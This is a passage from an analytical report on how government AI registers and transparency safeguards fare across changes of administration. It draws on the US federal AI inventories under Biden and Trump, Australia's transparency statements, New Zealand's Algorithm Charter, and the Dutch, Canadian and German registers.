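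The last row shows most clearly the risk of relying on statute alone, which can oblige a new mayor to create an office but doesn't fill its posts. Local laws require both the yearly report and the accountability office, and Mamdani inherited both within weeks of each other. His administration continued the report, which had been running for five years, but was late in starting the office, which needed money, staff and a director. DellaVigna and colleagues found much the same pattern in city letters.

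New York offers little evidence about how safeguards fare under hostile successors, because no Republican has been mayor since 2019 and no mayor has tried to repeal Local Law 35. A future Council could amend the law, and voters elect the whole Council on the same day as the mayor.

### Registers that began in the same month

Amsterdam and Helsinki would make a good pair for comparison, since both opened registers in September 2020 though no law required them to. Their politics have differed since then. Helsinki got new mayors after the municipal elections of June 2021 and April 2025, but the National Coalition Party has held the post since before the register opened.

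Amsterdam elected new councils in March 2022 and March 2026. The national government appoints Dutch mayors, and Femke Halsema stayed in the post after the 2022 election. The more relevant politician is the alderman in charge of digital affairs, because the parties divide up the aldermen's posts again after each election.

To compare the two registers fairly, a researcher would count new and updated entries in the year before and the year after each of these dates. Amsterdam officials have also been able to publish in the national register since December 2022, so the researcher would have to look for the same systems in both lists. Without those counts, it is too early to say whether either register survived or lapsed.

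## Linked records before and after a change of administration: the US federal inventories

US federal agencies drew up their 2024 AI inventories in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency and their 2025 inventories about a year later, under Donald Trump. Das and colleagues linked the two, which makes it possible to compare what the same agency wrote about the same system under a Democratic and a Republican president. No such comparison exists yet for Amsterdam or Helsinki. Agencies kept the inventory after the change of administration, and it grew by more than two-thirds, but they now answer fewer questions about the systems that could do people the most harm.

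### What Trump revoked and what he kept

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the inventory had four legal supports.

| Legal basis | Issued by | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960, December 2020 | Trump | Stayed in force |
| Advancing American AI Act, December 2022 | Congress | Stayed in force |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Biden | Trump revoked it in January |
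| Memo M-24-10, March 2024 | Biden's budget office | Trump's budget office replaced it in April |

Trump revoked Biden's order with Executive Order 14148, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* points out that the revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under Biden's order. The detailed rules were in M-24-10, a 2024 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on how agencies should govern their AI. The memo stayed in force for more than two months after the revocation, until M-25-21 replaced it on 3 April 2025. A 2020 law requires a memo of this kind, so the new administration could not easily have withdrawn the old one without replacing it.

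The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), kept the yearly inventory, citing the Advancing American AI Act as the reason. The act also limited how far OMB could shrink the list. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB called it impracticable to report every use of ordinary commercial software, but said agencies could not leave these uses out entirely because of "statutory obligations". Agencies now report them by ticking items on a list of 20 common tasks, such as drafting documents or writing code, unless the use is high-impact.

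The *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) protects the inventories less than it appears to. The budget director decides how agencies publish them, much as New York's law lets the mayor choose who compiles the city's yearly report. The inventory requirement also lasts only five years, ending between December 2027 and February 2028. Unless Congress extends it, the inventories will depend mainly on Trump's 2020 order when the next president takes office in January 2029.

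Because Trump had created the inventory, its survival in 2025 is weak evidence of how well a statute protects a safeguard from a hostile president.

### Fewer questions, more entries

The inventory had 10 fields in 2023, 62 in 2024 and 36 in 2025. The drop after 2024 exaggerates the loss of information, because 11 of the 62 fields were only spaces for explaining an answer of "other" or "no". Several others, of little use to most readers, covered how quickly an agency's staff could get computing resources. The Justice Department had left four such fields blank for all 189 of its entries.

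The cuts matter more in the questions asked only about riskier uses. Biden's budget office called these uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting", and Trump's merged the two labels into a single "high-impact" category.

| Questions about riskier uses | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, testing, known risks, independent review, monitoring, public consultation, appeals | Asked | Asked, mostly in new words |
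| Notice to the people affected, a way to opt out, differences in accuracy between demographic groups | Asked | Dropped |
| Whether the AI can act without a human, whether it influences harmful decisions, whether the agency asked for more time to comply | Asked | Dropped |
| Staff training, a fail-safe | Not asked | Asked |

Most of the dropped questions match duties that the new memo also dropped. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) found that both memos require impact assessments, testing and human oversight. Biden's also required plain-language notice, opt-outs and active steps against discrimination. Trump's calls for agencies to document effects on civil rights and offer appeals, and it exempts small pilot projects from most of the rules.

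The test for waivers did not change, though Langevin also considers the new grounds more permissive. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024), written under Biden, already allowed an agency's chief AI officer to waive a rule that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". OMB kept that wording under Trump.

The job of the chief AI officer, who maintains an agency's inventory, did change. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), these officers were now to act as "change agents and AI advocates" instead of "overseeing layers of bureaucracy". The official who lists an agency's AI systems therefore also has a stated duty to promote them, and the team behind Canada's directive may face the same conflict.

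The number of entries kept rising, to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. NASA supplied 407 of the 1,478 entries added in 2025. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman attributed the agency's increase, from 18 entries to 425, to a change in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects, rather than any great change in its use of AI. The overall increase is larger if measured from the first 2024 file, released that December, because the total then more than doubled. That file had just over 1,700 entries, according to MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700*.

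There is some evidence that officials now use the inventory to advertise adoption, which would be a case of conversion, the use of old rules for a new purpose. Eric Ueland, a deputy director at the budget office, welcomed the higher total at an industry event in April 2026 and noted how many large agencies had given chatbots to at least 10,000 employees. But Biden's officials had also presented the 2024 inventory as proof of investment in AI "for the public good", and the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* still does, so the two administrations' uses of the inventory differ only in degree.

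### How the researchers linked 1,332 pairs

The change of president did not cause the lack of lasting identifiers, because the budget office let agencies remove the identifier column in both 2024 and 2025. The 2024 file has no such column, and 704 of the 2025 entries have no identifier.

Das and colleagues first looked within each agency for titles that were identical, or nearly so, which gave 1,162 pairs. A program then scored every possible pair among the remaining entries:

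S = 0.72 × title + 0.20 × description + 0.08 × bureau

Each part runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording the two entries share. The program picked the best set of one-to-one pairs, and one researcher checked the pairs that scored at least 0.48 and had similar enough titles or descriptions.

Two entries from the Department of Homeland Security show why a person had to check the candidates. The Climate Change Assessment Tool and the DHS Asset Assessment Tool scored 0.51 for their titles and 0.18 for their descriptions. After weighting, these contributed 0.37 and 0.04, and the matching bureau added almost all of the 0.08 available. The combined score of 0.48 just reached the threshold, but the researcher rejected the pair because the tools were different. "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" had a combined score of only 0.51 and no shared wording in their descriptions,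 but the researcher accepted them as the same system. The researcher accepted 170 of the 186 candidates, which brought the total to 1,332.

These pairs cover 62 percent of the 2024 entries. The unmatched entries matter most among the riskier uses, which made up roughly 16 percent of the 2024 inventory by FedScoop's count, or about 340 entries. Das and colleagues could follow 272 of them, leaving about 70 unmatched. If agencies quietly removed all 70, the loss of scrutiny would be much larger than the matched pairs suggest.

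### Which uses lost their label

Under the 2025 rules, a use of AI is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services. The budget office also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects or deciding who gets a benefit. An official can exempt one of these uses by explaining in writing why it does not meet the definition. The inventory puts exempted uses in a separate category.

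| Rating in 2024 | Matched uses | High-impact in 2025 | Presumed high-impact, but exempted | Not high-impact | Left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects rights | 102 | 78 | 14 | 10 | 0 |
| Affects safety | 17 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Affects both | 153 | 139 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Affects neither | 1,045 | 13 | 44 | 902 | 86 |
| Blank or unclear | 15 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

Of the 272 uses that affected rights, safety or both, 228 (84 percent) stayed in the top category. Agencies exempted 16 and moved 28 out altogether. Uses that affected both rights and safety stayed most often, at 91 percent, compared with 76 percent of those that affected only rights.

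Few uses moved in the other direction. Agencies raised 13 of the 1,045 uses in the "neither" group to high-impact, along with eight that had no clear rating in 2024. After moves in both directions, the number of matched uses in the top category fell from 272 to 249, or 8 percent. Agencies moved another 44 uses from the "neither" group to the exempted group. They had to explain these exemptions, which added a little openness, but the duties for high-impact uses did not apply.

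The narrowing is real but modest so far. Among the matched uses, the share of riskier uses fell from 20.4 to 18.7 percent. The share across the whole inventory fell from roughly 16 percent to 12, but this overstates the narrowing because much of the drop comes from new entries that were never likely to be high-impact, such as NASA's research projects, only one of which carries the label. The number of uses in the top category grew from about 340 to 445, of which the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215, according to Government Executive (2026).

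Agencies gave little explanation for these changes. They had to give a reason for exempting a use but not for moving it straight out of the category, and they gave none for 18 of the 28 uses they moved that way. The exempted uses have more text but not much more information. Of all 110 exempted uses, matched or not, 109 have a justification, but there are only 69 different texts among them. The Justice Department used the same sentence, which more or less repeats the official definition, for all 32 of its exemptions, including one for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial search tool. The department described the tool's outputs identically in both years. In 2024 it rated the tool as affecting rights and left the question about its impact assessment blank, and in 2025 it no longer had to answer that question.

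Critics blame the definition. Valerie Wirtschafter, who studies the inventories at Brookings, told FedScoop that "principal basis" was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in Biden's White House, thought some officials might use it as a loophole, since AI usually informs a human decision and it can be hard to say whether it is the main basis for one. But Biden's memo had also used the phrase, according to Langevin and to Das and colleagues. If it is a loophole, agencies could already have used it in 2024, and they may have been more willing to do so in 2025.

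### Opposite changes at two departments

The linked entries also show how often an agency's answer to the same question appeared or disappeared. Das and colleagues compared answers only where the rules required one in both years, since a blank is not a failure if the agency did not have to answer. This left very few comparisons on the most important subjects. Agencies had to report on impact assessments in both years for only 26 of the 1,332 matched uses, and nine of those no longer had an answer in 2025.

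There were many more comparisons on four basic questions: how the agency obtained the system, what data the system used, whether the data included personal information, and whether the system had security approval. Agencies filled in 468 answers that they had left blank in 2024 and left 230 blank that they had previously given. The Justice Department accounted for 89 percent of the new answers, and Veterans Affairs for 84 percent of those left blank.

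Both departments had the same new president, memo and deadline, so these can't explain why they moved in opposite directions. The likelier causes are internal, such as who filled in the forms and how much time they had. The change of president could still have contributed indirectly, since it brings a new secretary and often new senior staff to every department. The inventories don't record who prepared the entries, so there is no way to check.

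The Veterans Affairs entry on the Care Assessment Needs Score, which estimates a patient's risk of hospital admission or death, is an example of what readers lost. In 2024 the department listed the data behind the score, including medical conditions, laboratory results and social history. It also reported that the model used race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status, and involved no personally identifiable information. In 2025 it left all three questions blank. The department completed its risk-management answers for most uses after a compliance deadline in April 2026, and moved the others into categories that did not require them. Some of the blanks on risk were therefore delays, but readers cannot tell delay from neglect in a snapshot of the inventory.

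Some new answers added little information. Many Justice Department entries on safeguards contain only a statement that the person responsible for the system had relied on the department's AI governance practices. These answers would look like an improvement if one only counted completed fields.

### One score under two presidents

The Hurricane Score is a more difficult case, because its entry lost information even though the system kept its rating and the Department of Homeland Security continued to answer questions about it. Immigration officials used the score to estimate how likely migrants released under supervision were to abscond. The department acknowledged in 2025 that an inaccurate score could make a person's requirements stricter or looser.

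| Subject | 2024 entry | 2025 entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of error | False positives and bias | False positives |
| Personal characteristics in the model | Included country of origin | Country of origin no longer listed |
| Contesting a result | An established process for raising a case | Law rules out an appeal |

In 2025 the department also added that the score was "one of many factors" in managing a case. It did not explain any of these revisions, and a reader of the 2025 entry alone would not know that the account had changed.

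Each row of the table has a more innocent explanation than a new administration deleting what embarrassed it. The department may have removed country of origin from the model, which would be an improvement and would also make bias a smaller concern. The question about contesting a result also changed, from a "fallback and escalation process" in 2024 to an appeal in 2025, so both answers could be true of the same procedure. To tell which explanation is right, an outsider would need the model's technical records, or at least a note from the department on what had changed.

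In July 2026 the department retired the Hurricane Score and three other uses. Biden's rules required agencies to keep retired uses in the inventory and mark them as no longer in use, but the 2025 rules require agencies to list a retired use in only one more inventory. The Hurricane Score could disappear from the current list within about two years. Anyone asking what happened to the people it assessed would then have to find the old files.

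### How much the change of president explains

The inventory had serious gaps long before Trump's return. Roughly half or more of agencies failed to publish their first required inventories, according to research that Das and colleagues review. In December 2023, Congress's auditors found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories they examined. Stanford University researchers later read agencies' plans for following Biden's memo and found that nearly half did not explain how the inventory would be made complete. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the 2024 inventory as a complete record from which 2025 declined.

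Das and colleagues could match only 254 of the 710 entries from 2023 (36 percent) to entries from 2024, although the president did not change between those years. Across the change of president, they could match 62 percent. Part of the difference comes from the form, which changed far more between 2023 and 2024. Even so, the figures are not evidence that the new administration made the record unusually hard to follow.

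The change of president very probably explains why the questions on notice and opting out disappeared. Biden's budget office introduced the notice and opt-out duties in March 2024, and there is no sign that it meant to drop them a year later. On his third day in office, Trump ordered a review of the AI policies he had inherited, and the memo that followed left those duties out.

The 44 uses that lost their label are much harder to attribute to the change of administration. The 2023 inventory had no ratings, so nobody can calculate how many uses would change category in a year without a new president. Some change is normal. Agencies first rated their uses under Biden's memo in 2024 and may have corrected mistakes a year later. If they would have moved 10 percent of the 272 out of the top category anyway (an invented figure), that would account for 27 of the 44, and the new administration would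 be responsible for 17 at most.

Agencies also have a reason to drop the high-impact label whoever is president. M-25-21 gave them until April 2026 to bring high-impact uses into line with the safeguards or stop using them. FedScoop reported that around that date several agencies revised their inventories, in some cases removing the label. Biden's memo had set a similar deadline of December 2024 and allowed extensions of up to a year, so the same pressure would have built up during 2025 if he or his party had stayed in power. Fung, Graham and Weil's theory of disclosure would predict this, because the agencies that bear the burden of reporting also decide which uses they must report.

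Comparing agencies would not isolate the effect of the new president, since the new memo reached all of them on the same day. The 2026 inventories should provide a first baseline, because they will cover a second year under the same president and, unless the budget office rewrites it, the same memo. If about one in six high-impact uses again loses the label, the losses of 2025 will look like ordinary turnover in the ratings. A much lower rate would point to the change of president, although relabelling around the April deadline will make that effect harder to separate from ordinary turnover.

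## Compliance reviews and interviews with officials

The United States does not yet have a second inventory made under the same president and the same rules. Studies of safeguards in other countries, in periods when no party lost office, suggest how much weakness to expect without a change of government. Australia is the most useful case. Labor won the 2022 and 2025 elections under Anthony Albanese, and in that time a compulsory transparency rule had patchy results and a planned advisory body never started.

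### Australia's AI transparency statements

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technology rules for federal bodies, required most departments and agencies to publish an AI transparency statement on their own websites by February 2025. There is no public register. In its statement, each body must explain why it uses AI, for what kinds of work, and how it protects the public from harm. It must also include any use that could significantly affect people without human review. The policy exempts defence and intelligence bodies, and it encourages but does not require bodies that are legally separate from the government, such as many museums, to comply. It sets no penalties.

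Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, searched for the statements six months after the deadline. There was no public list of the statements or of the bodies that had to write one. The researchers ran the kind of web search a technically minded citizen might try, then checked the websites of 198 federal bodies. After they published an article in October 2025 about how hard the statements were to find, the Digital Transformation Agency sent them its own list of 92 bodies, all of which it apparently counted as compliant.

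That perfect score is hard to trust. One of the 92 was the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which stopped operating in 2014 and for which the researchers found no website or statement. Five others belonged to Parliament, which the policy does not cover. The researchers also found statements from 23 bodies missing from the list. The policy might cover another 30 bodies, including the Australian Renewable Energy Agency, that seemed to have no statement. If all 30 were added to the 92, compliance would be about 75 percent.

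The researchers then read all the statements they had, 110 in total.

| What the statement says | Statements |
|---|---|
| The body does not use AI | 14 |
| Unclear whether the body uses AI | 5 |
| No mention of an accountable official | 11, of which 8 came from bodies using AI |
| An official exists, but no role or contact details | 7 |
| Repeats the official wording on human review | 19 |
| Nothing on human review | 14, of which 7 came from bodies using AI |

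In its statement, one of the 19, the Treasury said it does not use AI in ways that the public may interact with directly, or be significantly affected by, without human intervention. That could mean that the public never encounters the Treasury's AI, that the effects are small, or that a person checks the results. Much of the fault lies with the official wording, which combines separate questions, so a department can comply fully and tell readers almost nothing. IP Australia, which handles trade marks, did better by describing a checking tool that interacts with the public without human involvement.

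A second count, in November 2025, found a lower rate, with statements for 101 of 173 bodies, or 58 percent (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026, *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia*). Its list probably includes small councils and tribunals covered by a parent department's statement. Compliance in the same few months was therefore 100, 75 or 58 percent, depending on who drew up the list. Showing that compliance fell after an election would require using the same list before and after.

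The two studies also seem to disagree about monitoring. Pan and colleagues found monitoring measures in more than 92 percent of statements, while Weatherall and colleagues found that very few explain how the body monitors or evaluates its AI. The most likely explanation is that the first team counted any sentence about oversight, even a bare promise. The statements are short, with a median of 498 words, but readers need roughly a college reading level to understand them. They averaged 1.55 on a four-point test of plain language, compared with 1.84 for 50 other documents from the same government websites, so most of the difficulty is typical of official writing.

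These findings show that a compulsory safeguard can be weak from the start under the government that introduced it. They are not evidence of decline, because the statements were new and the counts were only a few months apart. Almost every statement gives some information about updating, such as a date or an interval, so a researcher could check in 2027 which ones had not been updated.

A new, stricter version of the policy, published in December 2025, requires agencies to keep a register of the AI uses it covers and to assess those uses every year. But agencies do not have to publish the register or the assessments, so the public may learn no more than before.

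### The advisory body that never started

Australia's government also planned a permanent AI advisory body, which the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced in 2024. It was to succeed a temporary expert group that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had set up to run until 30 June 2024. Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025) reports that the budget set aside A$21.6 million for the new body and the National AI Centre together, and that the body was to build on the group's work on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

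The recruitment took most of the following year. According to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, 275 people applied and the department had 12 nominees by February 2025. Husic asked the nominees for documents, and they then heard nothing for six months. Labor won the election that May, and Tim Ayres, also of Labor, replaced Husic. In August officials asked Ayres's office for permission to tell all the applicants that the body would not go ahead. His adviser agreed to tell only the 12 nominees. The public found out in December, when the department answered an opposition senator's questions. The selection process had cost A$188,337.

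The change of minister was probably the immediate cause. Husic had proposed both the advisory body and the guardrails it would advise on, and the government dropped both after he left the post. He had a shortlist in February but did not appoint anyone before the election, perhaps because the campaign began a few weeks later and Australian governments avoid major appointments during campaigns. If the members had already been meeting, Ayres would have had to dismiss them, which is harder than not appointing them.

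Another cause would have applied under any minister. The Productivity Commission, an independent government adviser, urged the government to pass new AI laws only as a last resort and to pause its work on the guardrails. Without that work, the body designing the guardrails had lost much of its purpose. The government replaced it with an AI Safety Institute, which has A$29.9 million, sits inside the industry department and has no standing seats for outside experts. The public service is also setting up an AI oversight committee, which should be fully operational by late 2026, according to iTnews' *Government minds to dominate federal AI oversight committee*.

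The shadow industry minister criticised the decision in a press release, *Labor Silences Business and Panders to Unions on AI*, complaining that businesses had lost their voice on AI (Hawke, 2025). A rival party can defend a safeguard, at least while it is out of office. Officials' prepared answers attributed the decision to the "rapidly evolving landscape of AI". British and Dutch ministers gave a similar reason for relying on changing groups of experts instead of standing boards.

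### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

New Zealand's governing party changed in late 2023, but much of the weakness in its safeguards predates that. Its Algorithm Charter, launched in July 2020 under a Labour-led government, is voluntary. Government agencies that signed it promised to explain how algorithms inform their decisions, work with Māori and with affected communities, check data for bias, protect privacy and human rights, and keep humans responsible. They were to apply these commitments most strictly to the highest-risk algorithms.

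The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the charter for the government in 2021. It confirmed the charter's general approach but found that agencies reported their algorithms to the public unevenly and incompletely. Its suggestions included better tools for assessing risk, a register updated every year, and a body to oversee the charter.

| Date | Event | Government |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Launch of the charter | Labour-led |
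| 2021 | Taylor Fry's review | Labour |
| October 2021 | Last update of the social development ministry's guide to building models | Labour |
| September 2023 | Last public news from the signatories' discussion group | Labour, just before the election |
| December 2023 | Release of an impact assessment toolkit | National-led, in its first weeks |
| End of 2025 | No published impact assessment from any agency | National-led |
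| 2027 | Central AI register due | Not yet known |

The toolkit is the most substantial thing officials built after the review. It came out within about a month of the new coalition taking office, so they must have done nearly all the work under Labour, and nobody cancelled it. In its first two years, agencies that introduced AI tools seem to have published only privacy assessments, which are narrower in scope. For technical matters, such as how to define a model's accuracy, the toolkit refers officials to the guide last updated in October 2021, which was already two years out of date when the toolkit appeared and has nothing on generative AI.

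The register has a similar history. Academics recommended one in 2019, and Taylor Fry did so again in 2021. Officials gathered information on algorithms across government for a report in 2018 and surveyed agencies' use of AI in 2024, so governments of both sides had much of what a register needed. Neither side had published one by the end of 2025, though the National-led government has set a date. The Ministry of Justice seemed to be the only signatory with an agency-wide list on its website by then.

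Two bodies outside the charter complicate the comparison. The Digital Council, a group of outside advisers, investigated how the public could come to trust automated decisions. The government shelved its report and dissolved the council. Without a date, it is unclear whether Labour or its successor dissolved the council, so the closure is not evidence for or against an effect of the change of government. The government's chief digital officer has since appointed an AI expert panel, which includes the author of the toolkit but has no oversight powers.

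The new government therefore inherited a promise that agencies were already keeping poorly, and had little reason to revoke it. Comparing 2022 with 2025 would show few published records in either year. The lack of records is more likely due to the commitment being voluntary, with no body to check compliance, than to the politics of either coalition.

### What Dutch officials and their critics said

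Interviews can explain why officials leave a register incomplete, which counts of entries cannot. For *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) interviewed 27 people in the Netherlands and analysed 33 policy documents. Some interviewees worked for public organisations that fill the registers, and the others came from the oversight authorities and outside watchdog groups that the registers are meant to inform. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023) gives an interim breakdown of 20 interviews, six with managers, seven with oversight authorities and seven with watchdogs.

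Those 20 interviews had taken place by October 2023, when Alexandra van Huffelen was still in charge of the digital portfolio, so most of the complaints date from before the PVV took it over.

The watchdogs and oversight authorities did not find the registers useful, and organisations disclosed selectively. According to the summary by Peljto and colleagues, the study also found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5 percent of entries included an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

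Nieuwenhuizen found that registers had one benefit, mostly for the organisations themselves. To complete an entry, officials have to ask whether the system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage the risks. She concluded that registers are a meaningful box-ticking exercise but not yet a meaningful transparency tool.

NL Digital Government, a government website, describes the experience of the Dutch competition regulator. Kari Spijker, who works on algorithm governance there, said that registration had made staff decide what they counted as an algorithm and given them a clearer view of the ones they used. After almost two years, the regulator had listed 15 algorithms. This made it a frontrunner among Dutch regulators, which suggests the work is slow. A government site is likely to choose a success story, but the account fits the interviews.

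Officials' incentives mostly work against maintaining a public register of algorithms. Open State (2024), a campaign group for open government, reported that public bodies treat transparency about algorithms as a risk, as Fung, Graham and Weil's theory would predict, and often lack knowledge of the algorithms they use. Officials also probably learn the most when they first compile the register and discover which algorithms they have. Updating an entry two years later takes time and teaches them much less, so entries can go out of date without anyone deciding to abandon the register.

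Open State estimated that organisations had published 2 percent of the government's impactful algorithms in the register's first two years. It also calculated that ministries had supplied 4 percent of the entries. Two months later, the member of parliament Doğukan Ergin claimed that organisations had registered only 4 percent of all algorithms. He may have taken that figure from Open State and confused the ministries' share of the register with the share of government algorithms that had been registered.

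### What the entries leave out

For *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) read all 409 entries in the first edition of Canada's register. The entries came from 42 of the more than 200 organisations in the federal government. About 86 percent described tools for government employees, and 44 percent described tools still in development. Nearly a quarter did not specify what data the system used.

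The entries described the technology better than the work around it. They rarely explained how staff learn to interpret a system's results, and many did not mention that the system could be wrong. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, for example, flags travellers and goods and draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. Its entry includes almost nothing on how officers review the flags.

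Chinook, a tool that immigration officers use to process visa applications, does not appear by name. It may appear under another name, or officials may have decided that it was not AI. Its absence is easy to notice because critics have written about it for years, but the same study could not have detected the absence of a system unknown outside government.

The omissions in Canada's register date from its first edition. They reflect the information the form required and what departments had available, so the way to see whether the record is deteriorating is to compare the next edition with this one, not with an ideal register.

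In Germany, Peljto and colleagues checked two platforms against a published proposal for a national register. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (marketplace of AI opportunities) lists systems in public administration. Plattform Lernende Systeme had 1,305 AI projects, mainly from research and industry. Neither platform publishes deadlines for entries or a requirement to update them. It is unclear whether either keeps old versions, so if an official rewrote an entry after an election, outsiders might not be able to tell.

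The marketplace has fields for the results of data protection assessments, but all those the researchers examined were empty. Participation is voluntary, and the researchers found no entries from the federal criminal police. Yet the number of active systems rose from 46 at the launch in January 2025 to 115 in May 2026, while Germany changed chancellor and governing coalition. Mission KI, another German initiative, closed in the same period. The marketplace helps officials find systems to reuse, which probably gives a new government a reason to keep it, as with Canada's register.

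The widest content study, by Das and Guha, matched the fields of different registers to 23 common subjects, which produced 187 pairs of a register and one of its fields. In 61.5 percent of these pairs, every eligible record had an answer, and in 12.8 percent, fewer than half did. The study gives no single figure for how many fields officials leave empty.

Average completion ranged from 54.9 percent in the American inventory to 100 percent in those of Argentina, Colombia, Mexico and Singapore. But the American inventory covers 21 of the 23 subjects, so an average entry answers about 11 or 12 of them, compared with five in Argentina's and eight in Singapore's. A government could raise its completion rate by deleting the questions that officials skip, as the American budget office partly did in 2025, but readers would then learn less.

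Das and Guha also provide the closest thing to an independent check on the registers' coverage. They compared national registers with Public Sector Tech Watch, the European Commission's collection of public-sector technology projects. They found 48 of its 65 Norwegian cases in Norway's own list, nine of its 168 Dutch cases in the Dutch register, and six of its 135 British cases in the British one. These are minimum figures, because the same system may have different names in two places, and many of the Commission's cases are pilots or belong to bodies that need not register. Norway's figure may be high only because one list drew on the other.

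Their search in June and July 2026 produced later counts for two registers, which are more useful for the question of turnover. The Dutch register had 1,507 entries, up from 1,214 the previous December, or about 45 more a month. That is close to the 40 a month added in early 2025 and below the 65 a month added that autumn, when a deadline was approaching. A new cabinet took office in February 2026, in the middle of the period, and the rate only fell back to about its early 2025 level.

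When the search ended on 11 July, the British standard had 133 records, eight more than in April. Publication had slowed to about three records a month, half the earlier rate, although the two totals may have been counted under different rules. The government announced the break-up of the science department after the search ended, so the slowdown apparently began before the reorganisation.

### Whether registers fail for lack of readers

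Some critics think registers decay mainly because few people use them. The Dutch interviews support this, since the people best placed to read the entries did not find them useful. The interior ministry had doubts early on, and within a year of the launch it commissioned ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), a study of how actual and potential users experienced the register. Neither German platform lets readers comment on individual entries, so an official who gets something wrong is unlikely to hear about it.

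The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), reported that only a few regulators were hearing about incidents with algorithms. It thought a lack of openness and of reporting duties might be one reason, and considered the register important for addressing this.

But legislators, journalists, auditors and academics do use the registers. In spring 2023 a member of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, pointed out in a motion that the Dutch register was not binding. Two years later Jesse Six Dijkstra noted in another motion there that officials had filled in very little of it, and ministries responded with plans. Journalists in New York have based stories on the city's yearly report, and state auditors examined its gaps under two mayors. In Australia an article by academics prompted the responsible agency to give them access to its list.

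Most of these users were interested in missing entries. A legislator can count the entries and complain that there are too few without reading any of them. This kind of scrutiny tends to produce deadlines, and the Dutch and British figures suggest that deadlines increase the number of entries. It does much less to correct empty fields or vague descriptions, which only someone who needed the information would notice.

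Low readership does not explain well how many entries a register has, since the Dutch register disappointed its readers in 2023 and has grown ever since. Low readership better explains why entries lack detail, although the lack of detail probably also reduces readership, because few lawyers or reporters will return to a register where they learned nothing the first time. A host could test this by improving the entries for one group of systems, such as fraud checks, telling welfare lawyers about them, and counting the corrections and questions it receives.
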